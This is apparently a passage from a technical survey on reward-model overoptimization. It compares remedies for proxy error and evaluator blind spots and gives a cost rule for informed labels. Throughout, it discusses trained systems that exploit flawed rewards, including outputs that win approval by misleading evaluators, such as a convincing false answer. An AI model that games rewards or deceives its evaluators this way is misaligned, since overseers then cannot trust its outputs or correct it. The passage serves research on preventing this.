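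The assumption of independent values is the most open to dispute, because it means that an agent learns nothing about other outcomes from learning about one, whereas reward models are useful because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, where $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance of reaching some outcome in a chosen group. They argue that this chance stays small because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But a capable agent may nearly always be able to reach some outcome in a broad group, such as all outcomes in which nobody has altered the simulator. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is 0.5, the bound in the example drops to about 5 bits. The argument therefore depends on the claim that no manageable set of broad categories separates good outcomes from bad.

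Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective as the designer watches the agent, lets it ask questions and gives it feedback. Their theorem doesn't cover objectives that change.

Goldilocks' Law is a theorem about fixed objectives. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some positive level of optimization pressure do better than acting without knowledge, provided that some equally uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem models limited capability as a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to those uninformed policies. It shows that a good level of pressure exists but not how to find it, which is also the difficulty with early stopping.

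More ratings help meet the bound only if they carry information about what the designer values, so comparisons by evaluators who can't see the relevant facts may not help at all.

### Remedies against causes

The table shows what each remedy does when only one cause is at work. The word in parentheses gives the main kind of support.

| Remedy | Proxy error | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Limits the damage without a better trade-off (experiment); can fail with heavy-tailed errors (theorem) | Limits the damage but still favors whatever misleads evaluators (theorem) |
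| Ensemble, averaged | Reduces errors that differ between models (experiment and theorem); leaves shared errors (experiment) | Leaves the error and can strengthen selection for it (argument) |
| Ensemble with a pessimistic score | Reduces overoptimization further, especially with noisy labels (experiment) | No repair, because the models agree on the error (argument) |
| More labels of the same kind | Raises the peak, with slow returns (experiment and theorem) | Makes the wrong reward more precise (theorem) |
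| New labels on optimized outputs | Reduces overoptimization over several rounds (experiment); can reinforce errors if the reward model is too simple (theorem and simulation) | Evaluators approve the same fault again (experiment, in the case of the robot hand) |
| Better-informed evaluators | No repair on outputs unlike the training data (experiment) | Raises true quality if the information reveals the fault (experiment) |

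The table's entry for KL penalties under missing information is based on the formula for the best penalized model. In that formula, an overrated output keeps an advantage however strong the penalty is. Stopping training early reduces the fault, but it also reduces everything else the reward encourages.

Lang and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons recover the evaluator's expected return and not the true one, which supports the entry for more labels of the same kind. No experiment described here varies the size of an ensemble while the evaluators lack a known fact, so the cells for ensembles rest on the simple model above. Such an experiment would be inexpensive, because researchers could hide a text from one gold model and measure quality with another that has the text.

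The table cell that pairs better-informed evaluators with proxy error is based on Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which the gold score fell even though the labels contained no evaluator error. Better information makes each label more accurate, but a reward model can still incorrectly score outputs unlike those it was trained on.

The last cell comes from the shopping study, in which training on simulated hindsight raised true utility for real users. The assistant still learned from a limited set of comparisons, so harder optimization could have exposed proxy error too.

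### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a label from an informed evaluator costs $c$ times as much as an ordinary one, because the evaluator reads the source or waits for the outcome. A developer with a fixed budget can buy many ordinary labels or fewer informed ones. The law that gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons can help the developer choose.

Let $N$ be the number of labeled responses that are relevant to a new prompt if the developer buys only ordinary labels. Let $s$ be the share of the variance in true quality that comes from facts ordinary evaluators can't see, and assume that these facts are independent of what they can see. Ordinary labels then help the system improve only the visible part of quality, which has variance $(1-s)\sigma^2$. Informed labels cover all of it but reach only $N/c$ responses. If the KL budget isn't the limit, informed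 labels have the higher ceiling when

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(N/c)} \;>\; \sigma\sqrt{2(1-s)\log N} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c < N^{s}.$$

| Share of quality that ordinary evaluators can't see | Highest price ratio worth paying, $N = 100$ | Highest price ratio worth paying, $N = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 3.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 |

As the dataset grows, each additional ordinary label adds less, so a developer should pay more for informed labels. If a tight KL penalty already limits the gain, extra ordinary labels add nothing, and informed ones are worth paying even more for. If the hidden attribute gets worse as the visible one improves, more ordinary labels can do harm, so the rule understates the value of informed ones.

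The rule compares ceilings under idealized assumptions, and real reward models fall short of those ceilings. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues varied what the evaluator knew, so their measurements don't test the rule. When labels are few, the formula also overestimates how much informed labels help. Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same data four times didn't help, but using four times as much data helped substantially. A developer should therefore buy enough labels to pass that threshold before paying more for each one.

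A pilot study can estimate $s$. Ordinary and informed evaluators rate the same few hundred outputs, and $s$ is roughly one minus the squared correlation between their ratings. Careless rating lowers the correlation and makes $s$ look too large, so some evaluators should rate the same outputs twice. The sample should include outputs from the optimized system, because training can increase the share of quality that evaluators miss.

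Many developers will want both kinds of label, but they should not simply pool them. Suppose ordinary raters prefer a convincing false answer in 70% of 9,000 comparisons, and informed raters prefer it in 10% of 1,000. The false answer still wins 64% of the combined comparisons, so a reward model trained without the source of each label will score it higher. Developers can instead mark which labels are informed in the reward model's input and use its prediction of informed ratings as the training reward. The ordinary labels then train the model on what all raters can see, and developers can collect informed labels mainly for the optimized system's highest-scoring outputs, where an undetected error does the most damage.
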